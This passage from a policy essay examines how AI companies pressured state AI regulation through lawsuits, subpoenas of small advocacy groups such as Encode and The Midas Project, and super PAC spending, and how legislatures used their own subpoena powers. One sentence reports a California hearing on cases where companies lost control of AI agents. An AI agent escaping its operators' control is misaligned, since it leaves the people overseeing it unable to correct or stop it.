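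Other states were already moving away from broad discrimination laws when xAI sued. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of that approach in 2026, but Virginia's governor had vetoed a comparable bill in 2025, Maroney had already narrowed his bill, and Colorado's leaders had wanted changes since 2024.

A lawsuit can usefully discourage legislators. If a court rules that a provision violates the First Amendment, other states ought to leave it out. A bigger worry is that a state will drop a lawful provision because it can't afford years of litigation. The lawsuit against Colorado came closest to this, because the state paused enforcement before any judge had ruled, but the legislature was already planning a rewrite.

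### What the subpoenas cost advocates

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project tried to buy legal insurance after OpenAI subpoenaed him. He told Field that every insurer turned him down and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

This is only Johnston's account, and the other insurers may have had different reasons for refusing a one-person organization. But the harm Johnston describes would outlast the subpoena. An advocacy group without insurance has to pay its own lawyers if a company sues it for defamation, and it might soften a report to avoid that risk without readers knowing what it had left out.

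Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved the three-person organization thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. At The Midas Project, a $20,000 legal bill would have used up more than a quarter of the previous year's income. Larger groups could pay such a bill more easily, but many people who work on state AI bills belong to small groups.

The subpoenas could also discourage people who never received one. Former OpenAI employees had spoken confidentially to The Midas Project for *The OpenAI Files*, and the subpoena sent to the group covered documents that could have identified them. Someone thinking of talking to such a group now has to consider whether OpenAI might read the conversation. Legislators who email advocates about a bill have a similar worry.

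Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the subpoenas were also "a bit of a distraction technique," because the press covered them instead of OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin had tried to avoid a similar distraction from SB 53 by keeping quiet about his subpoena until the bill was law. To that extent, the subpoena affected what he said in public, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

OpenAI's subpoena of Encode didn't stop SB 53. Encode helped shape the final amendments, and Newsom signed the bill less than two months after the subpoena was served. The subpoenas hurt their recipients, but Encode, the recipient most involved in SB 53, was still campaigning for AI regulation in 2026. Its experience may not be typical, because it had free lawyers and a great deal of public support. A group without either might have avoided the next bill, and some people may have decided not to start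 such a group at all.

### Whether election money frightens legislators

Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, Newsday reported. When Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November 2025, its leaders said they would "aggressively oppose" other politicians who followed a similar path, according to Pluribus News.

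Most state legislators had more reason to worry about Meta. Future Caucus reported that in 2025 the company announced two super PACs for state-level races, one in California and one nationwide, and said it was prepared to put tens of millions of dollars into each. That is a very large sum for state legislative races, and few candidates have allies rich enough to match it.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that super PAC money can decide whether a new officeholder supports a bill that the donors oppose. It counts more than $180 million before the midterms from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides of the regulation debate. But it doesn't show that any particular legislator changed a vote on AI, and one who did would be unlikely to say so.

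Legislators' public actions suggest that these tactics don't deter them. Bores said he wouldn't be intimidated, and by Calvin's account he rose from single digits in the polls after the attacks began. Fiefia made AI money an issue in his campaign and won his primary. Axios concluded after the June primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic."

Illinois passed its frontier law after Leading the Future made its threat, but this is limited evidence that such threats fail to deter legislators, because OpenAI, whose president helps fund the group, endorsed the bill. According to Engine, OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism," because rules from several big states can end up governing the whole market. Legislators who voted for the law were defying the White House more than OpenAI.

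California's legislators seem to have been the least worried. In 2026 they passed bills on chatbots, employers, health care and AI developers, and Newsom had signed several by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). One bill still awaiting his decision would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, which no other state prohibits.

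Bores and Wiener were unusual, though, because supporters of regulation spent millions to help them. If election money deters anyone, it's more likely to be a legislator in a close district who cares little about AI and expects no such help.

### Legislatures can use subpoenas too

Legislatures can also demand evidence, and lawmakers have begun to do so with AI companies. In September 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked five companies to testify at a hearing on AI safety. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic declined by the council's deadline, and Menin authorized subpoenas for the four companies other than Meta. Before the council served the subpoenas, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to testify, according to Stan (2026), in *New York City Council subpoenas Musk’s SpaceXAI over AI safety*.

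SpaceXAI, the company formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI, didn't answer, so Menin subpoenaed it, using the council's subpoena power for the first time (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*). The council was considering a bill to require outside validation of AI systems and a way for a human to shut them down. xAI had sued three states over their AI laws in the previous ten months, but that evidently didn't deter the council from confronting its successor.

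State legislatures have similar powers. Bloomberg Government's *States Turning Up Investigative Heat When Congress Falls Flat* (2025) describes the rules in four of them.

| State | Who can approve a committee subpoena | What can happen to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| California | The Rules Committee of the chamber | Arrest by the legislature's sergeant-at-arms, or a misdemeanor charge |
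| Florida | The House speaker after a committee vote, or the Senate president | A fine of up to $1,000, up to 90 days in jail, or both |
| New York | The committee's chair, vice-chair or a majority of its members | Enforcement under the rules for court subpoenas |
| Texas | Two-thirds of the committee | A fine of up to $1,000 and 30 days to 12 months in jail |

Lawmakers can often get answers without using these powers. On October 27, 2026, a California Assembly committee questioned AI executives and experts about how SB 53 was working and cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that lawmakers also asked the companies to help write the new rules.

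The New York and California inquiries show that legislators in two places with strong public support for regulation weren't intimidated. They are weaker evidence of how a part-time legislator would react in a state whose leaders agree with the White House.

### The case that this is ordinary accountability

Companies have a good argument that much of this pressure is a normal part of democracy. Legislators use public power, so the people they regulate should be able to criticize them, sue over their laws and campaign against them. An advocacy group that helps write a law also has some influence over that power, so voters have a legitimate interest in knowing who paid for its work, particularly if the money came from a competitor of a company the law would regulate.

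OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary defended the company's inquiries on that basis, telling The Decoder that the main goal was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors." The concern is plausible, given that Anthropic and its investors have put tens of millions of dollars into groups that favor AI regulation.

But a subpoena is a poor way to inform voters, because the documents go to the other side's lawyers and may never become public. A disclosure law would apply to every group that lobbies on a bill, including OpenAI's allies, and would give everyone the same information.

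A legal demand can also punish its target even if it fails. OpenAI got no documents from Encode, but Encode still needed lawyers, and Johnston couldn't get insurance. Broad requests make this worse, because someone has to search for every document they cover before anyone can argue about which ones matter.

The same objection applies to legislatures. When the New York City Council publicly questions a large company about products it sells in the city, the company can afford to prepare and everyone can hear the answers. But a committee that demanded all of a small critic's emails would impose much the same burden as OpenAI did. The critic would also have trouble suing the committee's members, as William Brandhove did in *Tenney*.

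A company that needs information from a small group can reduce the harm by asking a narrow question first and offering to pay the group's cost of responding. James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by covering the nonprofits' legal fees.
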